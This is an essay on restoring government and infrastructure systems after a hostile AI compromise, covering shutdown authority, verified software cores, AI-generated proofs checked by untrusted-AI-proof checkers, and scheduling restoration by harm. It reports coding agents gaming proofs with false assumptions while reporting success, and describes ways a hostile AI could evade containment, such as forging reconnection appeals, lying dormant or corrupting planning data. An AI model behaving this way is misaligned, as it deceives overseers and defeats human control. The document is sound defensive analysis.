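Permission given in advance would help. In December 2026, after reporting intrusions by AI agents across government and critical infrastructure, CISA called for such permission and for tighter access controls (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). A network engineer who already has permission to disconnect a building doesn't have to find a judge or a minister at night, but still needs to know where the cables are. Colgan and colleagues point out that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out the decision.

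Gruetzemacher would require higher approval for each stronger class of containment, and the highest political approval for Class 2. Infrastructure operators might need standing instructions to shut it down if leaders can't reach them. This could save time, but an AI that understood the rule could cause a blackout by cutting the leaders' communications. The rule should therefore also require other evidence of an attack, which operators can check for themselves.

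Authority over restoration is more scattered. In a declared grid emergency, the Energy Secretary can order a utility to serve a particular site first, and the Department of Homeland Security assigns priorities for circuits. The Cyber Unified Coordination Group could bring the agencies together, but the draft gives it the job of coordinating federal operations, and private companies own much of the equipment. A national recovery would need one named official who could move auditors and clean machines between sectors, with deputies to step in if that official were unreachable.

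The same official should not be able to reconnect networks alone. Banks, shops and the public would press for reconnection, and a hostile AI could add forged appeals and false reports that the danger was over. Gruetzemacher suggests requiring two people to prove their identities physically before restarting large power systems after an emergency shutdown. Governments could apply this rule to networks and also require the agreement of an auditor whose agency gains nothing from reconnecting early.

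Gruetzemacher notes that no single nation could manage an AI that had spread widely across borders without getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. Participants in all four RAND exercises wanted to work with China against a rogue AI, and thought setting up a private channel to Beijing beforehand would help. A government that had finished neutralizing the AI at home would still have to keep its cross-border data links closed if a neighbouring country restored its networks before removing its copies of the AI.

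## How small a checked core can be

Officials deciding what to restore first need to know how long each system takes to check. The estimates for hospitals and banks are based on an assumed eight hours per machine. That is realistic only if the machine runs very little code, or if auditors have already checked an identical one. At the 2018 workshop, Heather Adkins described two recoveries in which people tried to check everything, and both took far longer.

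One small organisation closed for a month to recover from an espionage attack. According to the National Academies proceedings, this kind of recovery is possible when the victim understands every source of the attack, but it is usually too expensive to be practical. After a general compromise, a country couldn't find enough clean hardware to recover this way, and its hospitals and power companies couldn't close for a month.

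The other was the check of 15 million lines of code after the 2011 Linux break-in. The attackers had done so much damage that staff also had to rebuild the systems. Police arrested one attacker, which gave investigators some idea of the intrusion's methods and extent.

### What one reading costs and misses

The time a check like this takes depends on how fast people can read code without missing too much. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had reviewed their own work. They found that reviewing at 200 lines an hour or slower was effective.

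The estimate of 75,000 hours for the Linux check uses that rate. Linux has kept growing since then, reaching 40 million lines in 2025 according to an article cited by Heiser (2026) in *seL4*. Reading that much code once would take 200,000 hours, or 100 person-years of 2,000 hours each. One person could read a 10,000-line program in 50 hours, or a little over a week.

One reading can leave bugs in the code, though. At the recommended speed, Kemerer and Paulk's developers found more than half of the defects in their code, and *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) puts the figure at 62% for defects introduced while writing code. Heiser's rule of thumb is one to three bugs per 1,000 lines, so a program of 10,000 lines would start with 10 to 30. If a reader finds 60% of them, 4 to 12 remain. A second reader who found 60% of the rest would leave about two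 to five, but people tend to overlook the same things, so the real number would probably be higher.

These figures are for accidental mistakes. An attacker designs a back door to look like ordinary code, and may need only one.

Auditors can check a small program in ways they can't check a large one. Five people can each read 10,000 lines independently in just over a week, and engineers can test the program far more thoroughly. They may even be able to prove mathematically that it does what it should.

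### Lampson's core and the traffic light

At the same workshop, Butler Lampson proposed securing only a small core of each system, which could restart the system in a clean state after a break-in. He compared this to a bank vault, which is expensive and inconvenient, so people keep only their most valuable things in it. According to the National Academies proceedings, the core would also verify the digital signatures on new software and keep a log for investigators. It would bring the clean state up to date by replaying a record of changes instead of loading a complete backup, which could lose recent work. After a general compromise, the signature check would need new keys, because a hostile AI might have copied the old ones.

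There can be little to check in a safety core. Lampson's traffic light, for example, has two safety rules, one about red and one about yellow. If the junction has two directions, each showing red, yellow or green, there are nine combinations, and five of them meet the first rule, that at least one direction must be red. An auditor can write all nine on a sheet of paper and test the real lamps against them.

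The rest of the software might measure queues, receive instructions from a traffic centre and adjust the timing for buses. It could be hundreds of thousands of lines long, and nobody would have to read them to prevent collisions, because this software could only send requests to the safety code. The safety code would reject a request for green in both directions.

Compromised software could follow both rules and still leave every light red all day. To prevent that, the safety code would also need a simple timetable that takes over if the lights haven't changed for, say, two minutes. The program would still be very small, but every extra guarantee gives auditors more to check.

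### The helicopter

Lampson warned that separating the safety code would be harder in a more complex machine. DARPA had already tried this on a helicopter in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Cofer (2018) writes that the team developed its methods on a small quadcopter, then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that in 2013 a red team hired by DARPA broke into the original helicopter's systems and could have crashed the aircraft or sent it anywhere. The helicopter has a flight computer, which controls the motors, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. The mission computer's software was one large application on Linux, so an attacker who got in through the camera could reach everything else.

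Boeing's engineers did most of the redesign themselves. In simplified form, it had four steps:

1. They put the whole application and its copy of Linux inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, on top of a small operating system kernel called seL4. This added no security by itself, but it made the next step possible.
2. They split the application between several virtual machines and allowed only narrow channels for messages between them.
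3. They rewrote the most important parts, such as the code that checks commands from the ground, as small programs that don't need Linux. They left the camera software in a virtual machine and assumed that an attacker could take it over.
4. They assessed the safety of the whole system, given what each part could do to the others.

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. The seL4 kernel is only about 10,000 lines long because it leaves out everything that can run elsewhere, including file storage, networking and the drivers that operate devices. A program can use an area of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies an object and what the holder may do with it. Researchers have proved that no program can gain authority or change data unless the system's policy allows it. For some processors, an automatic tool also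 proves that the compiled kernel matches its source code, so a compromised compiler couldn't add anything unnoticed.

In February 2017 the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Arizona with a safety pilot aboard (DARPA mentions two test pilots). The red team had all the code and documentation. Fisher explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the team had installed its own code alongside the camera software. During the flight, it attacked the mission computer through that code and through a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attacks took over some subsystems but couldn't affect safe flight, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

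This is strong evidence that a small core can confine a capable attacker who starts in the untrusted part of the system. But the designers knew where the attacker would start, whereas a hostile AI might already be in the flight computer's chips or in the tools that loaded the software.

According to Heiser, the proof took 11 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of code, not counting work on tools that later projects could reuse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, put the original effort at about 20 person-years. Even the lower figure is 22,000 hours, roughly 500 times as long as it takes to read the code once.

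Heiser adds that the effort grows with the square of the length of the specification, the exact description of what the program should do. Cutting a tenth of the specification saves about a fifth of the work, and cutting half saves three quarters.

### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

Nobody could spend 11 person-years on a proof during a recovery. AI has recently made proofs much faster to write, and people don't have to trust the AI because a program called a proof checker can check its work. Each step of a formal proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker applies those rules mechanically, however much ingenuity the proof took to find, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

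Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with two statements, x and y, each either true or false, and four conditions:

1. x is true or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

A solver is a program that searches for a combination meeting every condition. Sometimes it reports that none exists. In a security analysis, this result might mean that an attacker has no way in, so a wrong answer would be dangerous. The solver can support its answer with a certificate that lists which conditions to use and in what order. For example, suppose four conditions apply to x and y, each of which is either true or false. If x is false, condition 1 requires y to be true, which breaks condition 2, so x must be true. But if x is true, condition 3 requires y to be true, which breaks condition 4, so no combination works. A program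 that checks the certificate follows these steps without searching, so it can be small enough for someone to prove it correct.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a Unix-style kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days, including developing the method, which is less than one person-year even if both researchers worked on it every day. It uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel. Nobody has to read the proof, because a proof checker has accepted it. Reading its roughly 1.6 million lines would take four person-years at 200 lines an hour. The researchers still had to plan the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

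Their theorem also provides something close to the clean restart that Lampson wanted. A user can run an unverified program in a restricted mode, where it can print anything on the screen but can't corrupt the kernel. After the next restart, the theorem again fully determines what the system may print.

A recovery team might have only a few isolated computers, so it would need an AI small enough to run on them. Zhang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model that can run locally, and it proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports proving up to 77.6% of a set of seL4 theorems. People had already proved these theorems and worked out many of the supporting results, so verifying a new system would be harder.

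The safest arrangement is to let the AI write the proof but not the program. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an AI that did this for two widely usable encryption libraries. People set the specifications beforehand, and the AI didn't change the code that runs. Even a hostile AI in that role couldn't put a back door into the program, but it could still withhold a proof or try to exploit a flaw in the checker.

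AI systems have already cheated in simpler ways. Philipp cites a coding agent that replaced failing parts of a proof with assumptions and reported success. Another model learned to assume something false, from which any statement can be proved. Philipp's system therefore prevents agents from changing a specification once people have reviewed it, and lists every assumption that remains. In tests with planted defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the rules had six gaps that let some through. Philipp fixed the gaps and also found errors in three existing proof checkers. Auditors would be safer with two checkers written by different teams, and should accept a proof only if both checkers accept it.

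### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, so it can't reveal a mistake in the specification. For example, a program that keeps every traffic light red would meet Lampson's two rules. Similarly, Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem limits what xv6 may print without requiring it to print anything. You can easily run the system and see that it prints, but a test like that can't cover every situation.

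People therefore have to read the specification themselves, but it can be much shorter than the program. In *Formally verified 3D CSG*, permute describes a geometry program whose reviewer reads 93 lines of specification instead of more than 1,000 lines of AI-written code. At 200 lines an hour, that would take about half an hour instead of at least five, though formal specifications are probably slower to read than ordinary code.

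Proofs also depend on code that they don't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a serious memory error in the software that a proved program needed to run. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code that the seL4 proofs assume to be correct. One person could read both in about eight hours, and the foundation reports that people have reviewed them thoroughly.

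However, reviewers had missed a flaw that could crash the whole system, even in some verified configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix in July 2026 and said the flaw affected every earlier version. The flaw was in how the kernel managed the processor's cache, which the proofs assume is correct. The foundation later audited more of the code outside the proofs and thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the problems it fixed, according to *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel*. Even an untrusted AI's bug reports are useful because engineers can confirm each bug, but its assurance that there are no bugs would be worth very little.

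Philipp's guarantees do not cover attacks on hardware, the operating system or the machine that builds the software. After a hostile AI has been loose, hardware is the most serious of these gaps. An altered chip could run a proved program incorrectly or make the proof checker accept a false proof. Auditors could reduce this risk by running the checker on several computers of different makes and ages, preferably from sealed storage, and comparing the results.

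They would also have to confirm that each machine contains the program the proof covers. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem covers the exact bytes of the kernel, so staff could read the bytes out of a machine with separate equipment and compare them with a copy from before the attack. This is much quicker than an audit, so eight hours per machine could be a reasonable estimate.

### Cutting down a control room

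Engineers could apply the same approach to a grid control room by removing features until what remains is small enough to check. Suppose, for illustration, that a control room operates 60 substations with two million lines of software, which would take 10,000 hours to read once. Engineers would list what the software does, then remove one feature at a time, starting with the one operators would miss least. For each feature removed, they would record what replaces it and what the replacement would require.

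| Feature to cut | What replaces it | Cost of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' remote access and office network links | Site visits and telephone calls | Speed: repairs wait for someone to travel |
| Market and billing | Fixed schedules, with payment settled later | Little at first, though power may cost more to generate |
| Historical records | A paper log | Speed: faults take longer to investigate |
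| Animated map | A printed diagram and a plain list of readings | Speed: operators take longer to notice a pattern |
| Demand forecasts | Printed figures from earlier years | Safety: a bad guess could leave too little generation |
| Checks on what happens if a line fails | A model on a clean laptop, such as SUGAR | Safety and speed: staff must enter data and may miss an overload |
| Automatic adjustment of generators | Calls to power stations | Staff and speed: someone must make the calls, and frequency varies more |
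| Alarms | People watching the readings | Staff and safety: a tired operator may miss one |
| Remote switching | Crews at the substations | Staff: about 250 people for round-the-clock cover |
| Remote readings | Crews reading meters and reporting by radio | Safety and speed: readings are minutes old |

The control room could do without automatic adjustment of generators, and everything less essential, at least for a while. Alarms, remote switching and remote readings are harder to give up, because people at the substations would have to do that work. Keeping one person at each of 60 substations around the clock takes 252 people, at 4.2 per site, or about 10,000 hours of work a week.

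A small system that does these three jobs would take much less work to check. Heiser describes LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, and gives an example design in which most parts have fewer than 500 lines. Its driver for one network device, written by a second-year student, has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. If the control room needed six parts of 500 lines and two drivers of that size, auditors would have to read about 4,100 lines, plus the kernel code that the proofs don't cover. Three people could each read those 4,100 lines in a combined total of about 62 hours. Checking a controller at each of 60 substations, at eight hours apiece, would add 480 hours.

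Fifteen auditors could do all this in about a week if they had a way to inspect the controllers. In two days, they could check the controllers at the 20 substations that are hardest for crews to reach, which would free 84 people for other work. An auditor's hour is much scarcer than a line worker's, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it still suggests that remote switching deserves an early audit and the animated map doesn't.

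One of the six parts should be a separate safety check on commands, like the rules in the traffic light. Amazon added similar checks after an authorised administrator mistyped a command in 2017 and disrupted its storage service for several hours. Stephen Schmidt of Amazon told the 2018 workshop that the company limited how fast staff could remove capacity and required two people to authorise commands at that level.

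A control room could limit remote commands to opening three breakers every ten minutes. An intruder who wanted to open 50 breakers, about as many as attackers opened in Ukraine in 2015, would then need more than two and a half hours, which would give staff time to cut the data link. But the limit also creates a safety risk, because operators sometimes have to disconnect customers quickly to save the rest of the grid. Two operators with physical keys could override the limit.

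As Boeing did with the camera, engineers could also keep the old map software in a virtual machine, where it could receive readings but not send commands. A compromised map could still mislead operators, so they would have to check the plain list of readings before switching anything.

A utility would need to build this system before an attack. The helicopter project took more than three years to get from the red team's first success to the final flight. AI can now shorten the work, but Heiser notes that designing a good system on seL4 requires rare expertise. Most successful projects have involved seL4's creators or hired several graduates of the university where Heiser works. A country could store the finished system with its proof, its checkers and a printed specification, and train its own engineers to use them.

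### Can a small core serve an automated society?

The obvious objection is that modern societies can't run on printed diagrams and telephone calls. Automation lets a few people do work that once took many, and the others are gone or have lost the skills, so a country may be unable to find the 250 extra workers a control room would need to keep running. Adkins expected that by 2050 computing would operate at too large a scale to rely on people working alongside machines, and wanted computers to learn to defend and recover themselves.

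But a small core can include some automation. Lampson's traffic light would change by itself, and the helicopter flew its whole route without help while under attack. Heiser reports that the Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in mass-produced electric cars since 2024. Engineers can keep any automation that is simple enough to check, and add more as auditors become available. The cores proposed for hospitals and banks also keep some computers, because people can't analyse blood by hand or quickly add up thousands of payments.

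Some large programs can also stay in use if their answers are easy to check. For example, an untrusted AI could propose a sequence for reconnecting a city to the power grid. A small program could then test each step against the equipment's limits and reject any that would overload a line. Nobody would have to know how the AI found the sequence, but an engineer would have to check that the small program had accurate readings and a correct list of limits.

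The objection is much stronger for functions whose answers are hard to check. Nobody can write a short specification for software that interprets a brain scan, and a wrong answer can look as convincing as a right one. A national food distributor that uses AI to predict what thousands of shops will need next week has the same problem. A simple program could check that no lorry is overloaded, but not that the right food is going to the right town. Until auditors can check such a system in full, the choice is to use it at some risk, replace it with a much cruder method, or do without.

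## Working out an order: a scheduling example

Once auditors have estimated how long each core takes to check, officials can compare different orders of restoration by adding up the harm each would allow. Operations research, which uses mathematics to plan the use of limited people and equipment, has many models for this. *A Review on Response Strategies in Infrastructure Network Restoration* (Biswas, Çavdar and Geunes, 2024) covers more than 150 papers on repairing power, road, water, oil and gas networks. Those models mostly schedule crews to repair physical damage, but the arithmetic is the same for auditors checking computers.

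*Scheduling Post-Disaster Repairs in Electricity Distribution Networks* (Tan, Qiu and colleagues, 2017) measures the "aggregate harm" of a power cut. It gives each place without power a weight for its importance, multiplies the weight by the time until power returns, and adds up the results. To do the same for a whole country, officials would estimate how much harm the loss of each function does per week, multiply that by the number of weeks until the function returns, and choose the order with the lowest total. If the loss of medicine does 6 units of harm a week and medicine returns after nine weeks, it adds 54 to the total.

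### Five functions and one audit crew

In this example, a country has only one crew of trusted auditors. The crew can restore only one function at a time, so each week spent on one function delays all the functions after it. The numbers are illustrative.

| Function | Weeks of work | Harm per week while missing | Harm divided by work | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | Nothing |
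| Grid | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | Communications |
| Medicine | 3 | 6 | 2 | Grid |
| Payments | 3 | 4 | 1.33 | Grid |
| Defence | 2 | 2 | 1 | Communications |

If no function needed another, the best order would be easy to find. *Elements of Scheduling* (Lawler, Queyranne and colleagues, 2020) explains a rule that W. E. Smith published in 1956, which is to do jobs in descending order of harm divided by work. For example, if the crew does payments before defence, defence waits three extra weeks, which adds 6 units of harm. If it does defence first, payments wait two extra weeks, which adds 8. Payments should therefore go first, even though they take longer. Any order that breaks the rule contains at least one pair of neighbouring jobs that the crew could swap to reduce the total harm.

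The grid has the highest ratio but can't go first, because it needs communications, which have a lower ratio than medicine. Planners therefore have to rank groups of jobs as well as single ones. Losing communications and the grid does 13 units of harm a week, and restoring both takes six weeks, which gives a ratio of 2.17. That is higher than the ratio for any other job or group the crew could start with, so the crew should restore these two first, then medicine, payments and defence.

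Correa and Schulz (2005), in *Single-Machine Scheduling with Precedence Constraints*, describe the general method, which goes back to Jeffrey Sidney's work in 1975. Planners look at every group of jobs that needs nothing outside the group, schedule the one with the most harm per week of work first, and repeat with the remaining jobs. They still have to order the jobs within each group, and no known method always finds the best order quickly for a large set of jobs with complex dependencies. But any order that respects both the groups and the dependencies causes at most twice the minimum harm.

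The table compares the best order with one that moves defence up to second place.

| Function | Week it returns, defence last | Harm | Week it returns, defence second | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Grid | 6 | 60 | 8 | 80 |
| Medicine | 9 | 54 | 11 | 66 |
| Payments | 12 | 48 | 14 | 56 |
| Defence | 14 | 28 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | | 196 | | 216 |

Defence returns ten weeks earlier in the second order, which saves 20 units. But the grid, medicine and payments all return two weeks later, which loses 40.

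Only eight of the 120 possible orders respect the dependencies, so an official can check them all on paper. The worst of the eight causes 222 units of harm, 26 more than the best. Biswas and colleagues note that planners must trade the quality of a plan against the time they spend finding it. In this example, each week of delay adds 25 units, the combined weekly harm of all five missing functions. Officials who spent much more than a week settling on the best order would therefore cause more harm than if they had started with the worst of the eight on the first day.

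### Tests on larger networks

Tan and colleagues tested their method on a standard model of a local grid with about 2,500 lines, all damaged, and ten repair crews. They compared it with the stated practice of two American organisations. FirstEnergy, a power company, first repairs the faults that affect the most customers. The Edison Electric Institute, an industry association, describes restoring the most customers in the least time, which is close to Smith's rule. Tan and colleagues also counted the customers who could be reconnected later because of each repair.

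All three methods took about the same time to finish, but around the halfway point Tan and colleagues' method had restored roughly 10% more of the network. This was a single simulated case with mostly random weights, so the 10% may not apply elsewhere. *Restoring Infrastructure Systems*, by Nurre, Cavdaroglu and colleagues, explains why ranking single repairs is short-sighted. If three lines in a row are broken, repairing only one reconnects nobody, so each repair looks worthless until planners consider all three together.

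The model closest to a national recovery covers several kinds of infrastructure. *Interdependent Network Restoration* (Sharkey, Cavdaroglu and colleagues, 2014) uses data from New Hanover County, on the North Carolina coast, to simulate a Category 3 hurricane that damages 69 parts of the power, telecommunications, water and wastewater networks. Each network has two repair crews and about a week for repairs. The telecommunications, water and wastewater networks depend on electricity at 237 points.

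They first calculated the best plan for a single manager running all four networks. When each network instead planned separately, assuming the others would be working again immediately, restoration was 15.24% less effective. The loss fell to 9.47% when the power company announced its plan and the others adjusted theirs. Losses were larger in an invented county with heavier damage and more dependencies. With two crews per network, separate planning there made restoration 27.85% less effective, and one round of sharing plans reduced the loss to 17.71%. Further rounds did not reliably help, because each network was adjusting to plans that the others were about to change.

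These results support giving one official authority over restoration, and suggest that publishing plans is a useful second best. The loss from separate planning could be larger after a general compromise, because each network in the simulated counties had its own crews, while hospitals and power companies would compete for the same auditors. They would also have to share their plans on paper or over a checked link, since a hostile AI could use the plans too.

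A fixed list of priorities can also go wrong when supplies change. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Resilience Enhancement of Electricity-Computing Interdependency System against Contingency*, modelled a city whose hospitals, banks and waterworks need both electricity and a data centre. With 30% of normal power, putting the data centre first left nothing for anyone else, and the city stopped functioning. With 60%, putting it first worked better than giving it low priority. A plan that accounted for dependencies and adjusted to the supply gave the data centre no power during the worst shortage. This plan scored 0.553 on a scale where 1 means everything works throughout, compared with 0.449 and 0.433 for the two fixed lists.

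### Splitting the grid

In the imaginary country, the grid takes four weeks because the crew checks all of it before starting on medicine. Suppose engineers can separate a core that takes one week to check, and restoring it removes 7 of the 10 units of weekly harm caused by the grid being down. The rest takes three weeks to check, and restoring it removes the other 3 units. Medicine and payments need only the core.

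| Job | Weeks of work | Harm per week | Week it returns | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Grid core | 1 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| Medicine | 3 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Payments | 3 | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| Defence | 2 | 2 | 11 | 22 |
| Rest of the grid | 3 | 3 | 14 | 42 |
| Total | | | | 163 |

The total falls by 33 units, from 196 to 163, although the crew does the same 14 weeks of work. This saving is larger than the gap between the best and worst orders for the undivided grid. In this example, an engineer who finds a small core is therefore more useful than an official who perfects the ranking. The rest of the grid now ties with defence at the end of the list, since both have a ratio of 1.

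Officials could split defence in the same way. If a way to check missile warnings took half a week and removed 1.5 of defence's 2 units, its ratio would be 3. The check would then come straight after the grid core and before medicine, and the rest of defence would come last.

### How much checking to skip

Suppose the crew checks communications for one week instead of two. Everything then returns a week earlier, which saves 25 units. But the crew might miss something, and the hostile AI could then use the communications network to reinfect the other functions. If this happens after the crew has restored everything, the crew has to start again with a full check, which adds another 163 units. Saving the week is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of having to redo everything is below 25/163, or about 15%.

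That chance would be hard to estimate, but 15% is a demanding limit for a network that a capable adversary has already breached. A full check can miss things too, so officials should compare the limit with the extra risk from the shorter check.

The short check is much less risky if the crew finds the problem early. If the crew discovered at the end of the first week that communications were still compromised, it would lose only that week, and the total would be 188. The short check would then be the better choice as long as the chance that communications were still compromised was below 50%. But a hostile AI could stay quiet until the crew had restored everything, so 15% is the safer limit.

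Isolation also changes the calculation. Suppose hospital machines have no network connection, so a mistake there can't spread. Cutting a week from the medicine check brings medicine and everything after it forward by a week, which saves 15 units. If the check fails, the crew has to redo only medicine, which takes three weeks and adds 18 units, so the shorter check is better unless the chance of failure is above 83%. That threshold isn't suitable for a hospital to use as it stands, because it leaves out patients who receive the wrong treatment before anyone notices. The example does show how much checking time a country can save by keeping functions disconnected from one another.

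Auditors also have to decide what to test first within a single machine. If one failed test is enough to reject the machine, the rule from Lawler and colleagues is to divide the time each test takes by the chance that the part fails it, and to start with the lowest result. Suppose testing the firmware takes 40 hours and has a 50% chance of finding a compromise, while testing an application takes 10 hours and has a 5% chance. Starting with the firmware takes 45 hours on average, and starting with the application takes 48. The rule assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful here, since an AI that has altered the firmware has probably reached the application too.

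### Training auditors first

The crew could also spend its first two weeks training more engineers, or building and checking a tool that reads the contents of a controller, before restoring anything. If this doubles the speed of all later work, the total falls from 163 to 131.5. The two weeks of waiting add 50 units, and the later work adds half of 163, or 81.5.

Communications return in week 3 instead of week 2, and the grid core returns half a week later than before. Medicine returns a week earlier, in week 5, and the crew finishes in week 9 instead of week 14. Preparation of this kind reduces the total as long as it takes less than about 3.3 weeks. If it takes two weeks, it has to make the crew at least 44% faster to reduce the total.

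Sharkey and colleagues model a similar relationship, which they call effectiveness precedence. Crews can clear a flooded tunnel without electricity, for example, but they do it faster once the pumps have power. A planner who ranked tasks by the direct harm of delaying them would put auditor training last, because a late course harms nobody directly.

It may be politically impossible to leave a country without communications for an extra week so that auditors can attend a course. The crew could instead restore communications and the grid core first and then spend two weeks on training. The total would be 147.5, which is 16 more than if the crew trained at the start but 15.5 less than if it never trained. Utility crews could also operate substations by hand in the meantime, so the public would see some progress.

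The larger risk is that the new capacity isn't trustworthy. A faulty tool would make the same mistake on every machine, and a hurried trainee might approve systems that an experienced auditor would reject. Auditors could test both by planting known faults in spare machines and counting how many each finds.

### Where the weights come from

Auditors can measure how long a check takes, but the harm figures require judgement. They combine deaths, public disorder and damage to the country's ability to rebuild, so somebody has to decide how much of one is as bad as a given amount of another. If medicine's 6 units stand for 600 deaths a week, then giving payments 4 units means judging a week without payments to be as bad as 400 deaths. Some of those might be actual deaths, among people who couldn't buy food. The rest reflects a judgement about how bad hunger, looting and lost livelihoods are.

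Most published models either rely on someone else to make this judgement or build it in without justification. Tan and colleagues expect utilities to supply the weights. Sharkey and colleagues score each of their four networks from zero to one and add the scores, so wastewater counts as much as electricity. Zheng and Yang give hospitals and financial institutions the same weight. *Distribution Grid Reconfiguration and Restoration via Linearizable Multi-phase Power Flow Modeling* (2026) maximises the energy supplied over the whole restoration, which favours a factory over a clinic that uses less electricity.

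Medical ethicists have debated a similar question, whether people who can help others should get scarce treatment first. *Whom Should Be Saved?* reports that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues recommended giving priority to front-line health workers and people who keep critical infrastructure running. A nurse who recovers can treat other patients, much as a restored grid can power a hospital.

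This argument calls for caution. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a guide for neurosurgeons, accepts an exception for health workers but warns that a patient's usefulness to society is generally a subjective and unfair criterion. The selection of dialysis patients in Seattle in the 1960s shows how this can go wrong. According to *Ethical Dimensions of Public Health Actions and Policies*, a committee of seven laypeople and two doctors used social as well as medical criteria to choose who would receive the scarce treatment, and passed over children in favour of heads of households.

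Emanuel and Persad (2023), in *The Shared Ethical Framework to Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, distinguish helping people who can help others from rewarding people for past sacrifices. They argue that African countries should receive a new malaria vaccine according to how much illness and death it would prevent there, not as a reward for taking part in the research. Similarly, members of the public in *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens* gave moderate support to putting health workers first because they might save others, but little support to doing so out of gratitude. Some objected that a health worker who recovers may not go back to work.

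A defence ministry might ask for early restoration because it will protect everyone else's recovery. Officials should then ask which functions it would protect, and how soon. If the ministry can't answer clearly, it is asking for priority based on its general importance.

Emanuel and Persad call the ability to help others instrumental value. In a passage quoted in *Drug Shortage and Ethical Issues*, they say it is "not an independent value", because it matters only for the good it makes possible elsewhere. This distinction is useful for setting weights. In the imaginary country, the grid's 10 units should cover only direct harm, such as cold homes and spoiled food. The dependencies already account for the grid's usefulness to hospitals and banks, so adding units for it would count the same benefit twice.

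A function can rank high solely because other functions depend on it. Suppose that losing the undivided grid did no direct harm. Restoring it would still make medicine and payments possible, and the three together would remove 10 units of weekly harm for ten weeks of work. Their ratio of 1 would match defence's, so the grid would still tie for second place. Some models account for dependencies through weights instead. *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (2026) gives generators far higher weights than customers, to encourage early recovery of the generators that later steps rely on. This is a reasonable shortcut for engineers restarting a grid, but in a national plan such weights would make it hard to tell how much of a function's weight reflected the direct harm of losing it.

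In *Pandemic Justice*, Rosamond Rhodes makes the more basic objection that the values Emanuel and colleagues proposed in 2020, which include maximising benefits, equality and priority for the worst off, are inconsistent with one another. A single harm figure doesn't solve this problem and can hide a choice to help the most people instead of those in most danger, so officials should publish their reasons along with the figures.

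They don't have to agree on every figure, because many disagreements wouldn't change the order. Defence has an assumed weight of 2 and would need more than 5 to go ahead of the undivided grid. Once engineers have separated the grid core, defence would need more than 14 to go ahead of the core, but only more than 4 to go ahead of medicine and more than about 2.7 to go ahead of payments. It is therefore worth arguing about whether defence deserves 2 or 5, but not about whether it deserves 2 or 2.5.

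### Growing harm, wrong estimates and a hostile AI

The calculation assumes that each missing function does the same harm every week. Tan and colleagues write that the costs of a power cut rise exponentially with its length, and many other functions probably become more urgent too. Suppose the loss of payments does only 1 unit of harm a week for six weeks, while people use cash and credit, and then 10 a week once suppliers stop delivering. Over nine weeks this adds up to 36, the same as before. But the crew should now restore payments before medicine, which reduces total harm from 163 to 151.

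Fixed deadlines are easier to handle. If hospitals run out of supplies at the end of week 7 and medicine takes three weeks to restore, the grid core has to be ready by the end of week 4. The core takes a week to restore, so communications have to be ready by the end of week 3. Lawler and colleagues show that working backwards like this, and then doing the jobs in order of their deadlines, meets every deadline if any order can.

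Estimates of work will often be wrong, but the errors may affect the total much more than the order. If the grid core took three weeks instead of one, the total would rise from 163 to 207, but the best order would stay the same. The crew should do defence before the core only if the core would take more than 11 weeks. *Multi-agent Power Grid Restoration Under Uncertainty Considering Coupled Transportation-Power Networks* (2025) deals with uncertain repair times by choosing how many crews of each type to have ready, then working out a schedule for each of three sets of repair times. Officials could do the same with a low, middle and high estimate for each audit, and recalculate every week as the crew learns more.

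A hostile AI that reacts to the plan is much harder to allow for. *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems* (2026), a review of research on keeping grids running, finds that some restoration models assume central coordination is still available, while others include cyber failures but treat them as limited and independent of one another. An adversary would try to make failures happen together, at the worst time. In the example with the divided grid, delaying communications by a week adds 25 units of loss, while delaying the last job by the same time adds only 3. Guards and spare equipment should therefore go mainly to the early jobs.

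An adversary could also corrupt the figures that planners use. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes how an attacker could alter the data behind forecasts of electricity demand. Operators who relied on those forecasts might connect more customers than their generators could supply, and the restart would fail. A national plan would be vulnerable to the same attack if its estimates came from compromised computers. Officials should collect the estimates from people they can question in person and do the sums on paper. For a longer list of functions, they could let an untrusted computer suggest an order and have a clerk check it by hand.
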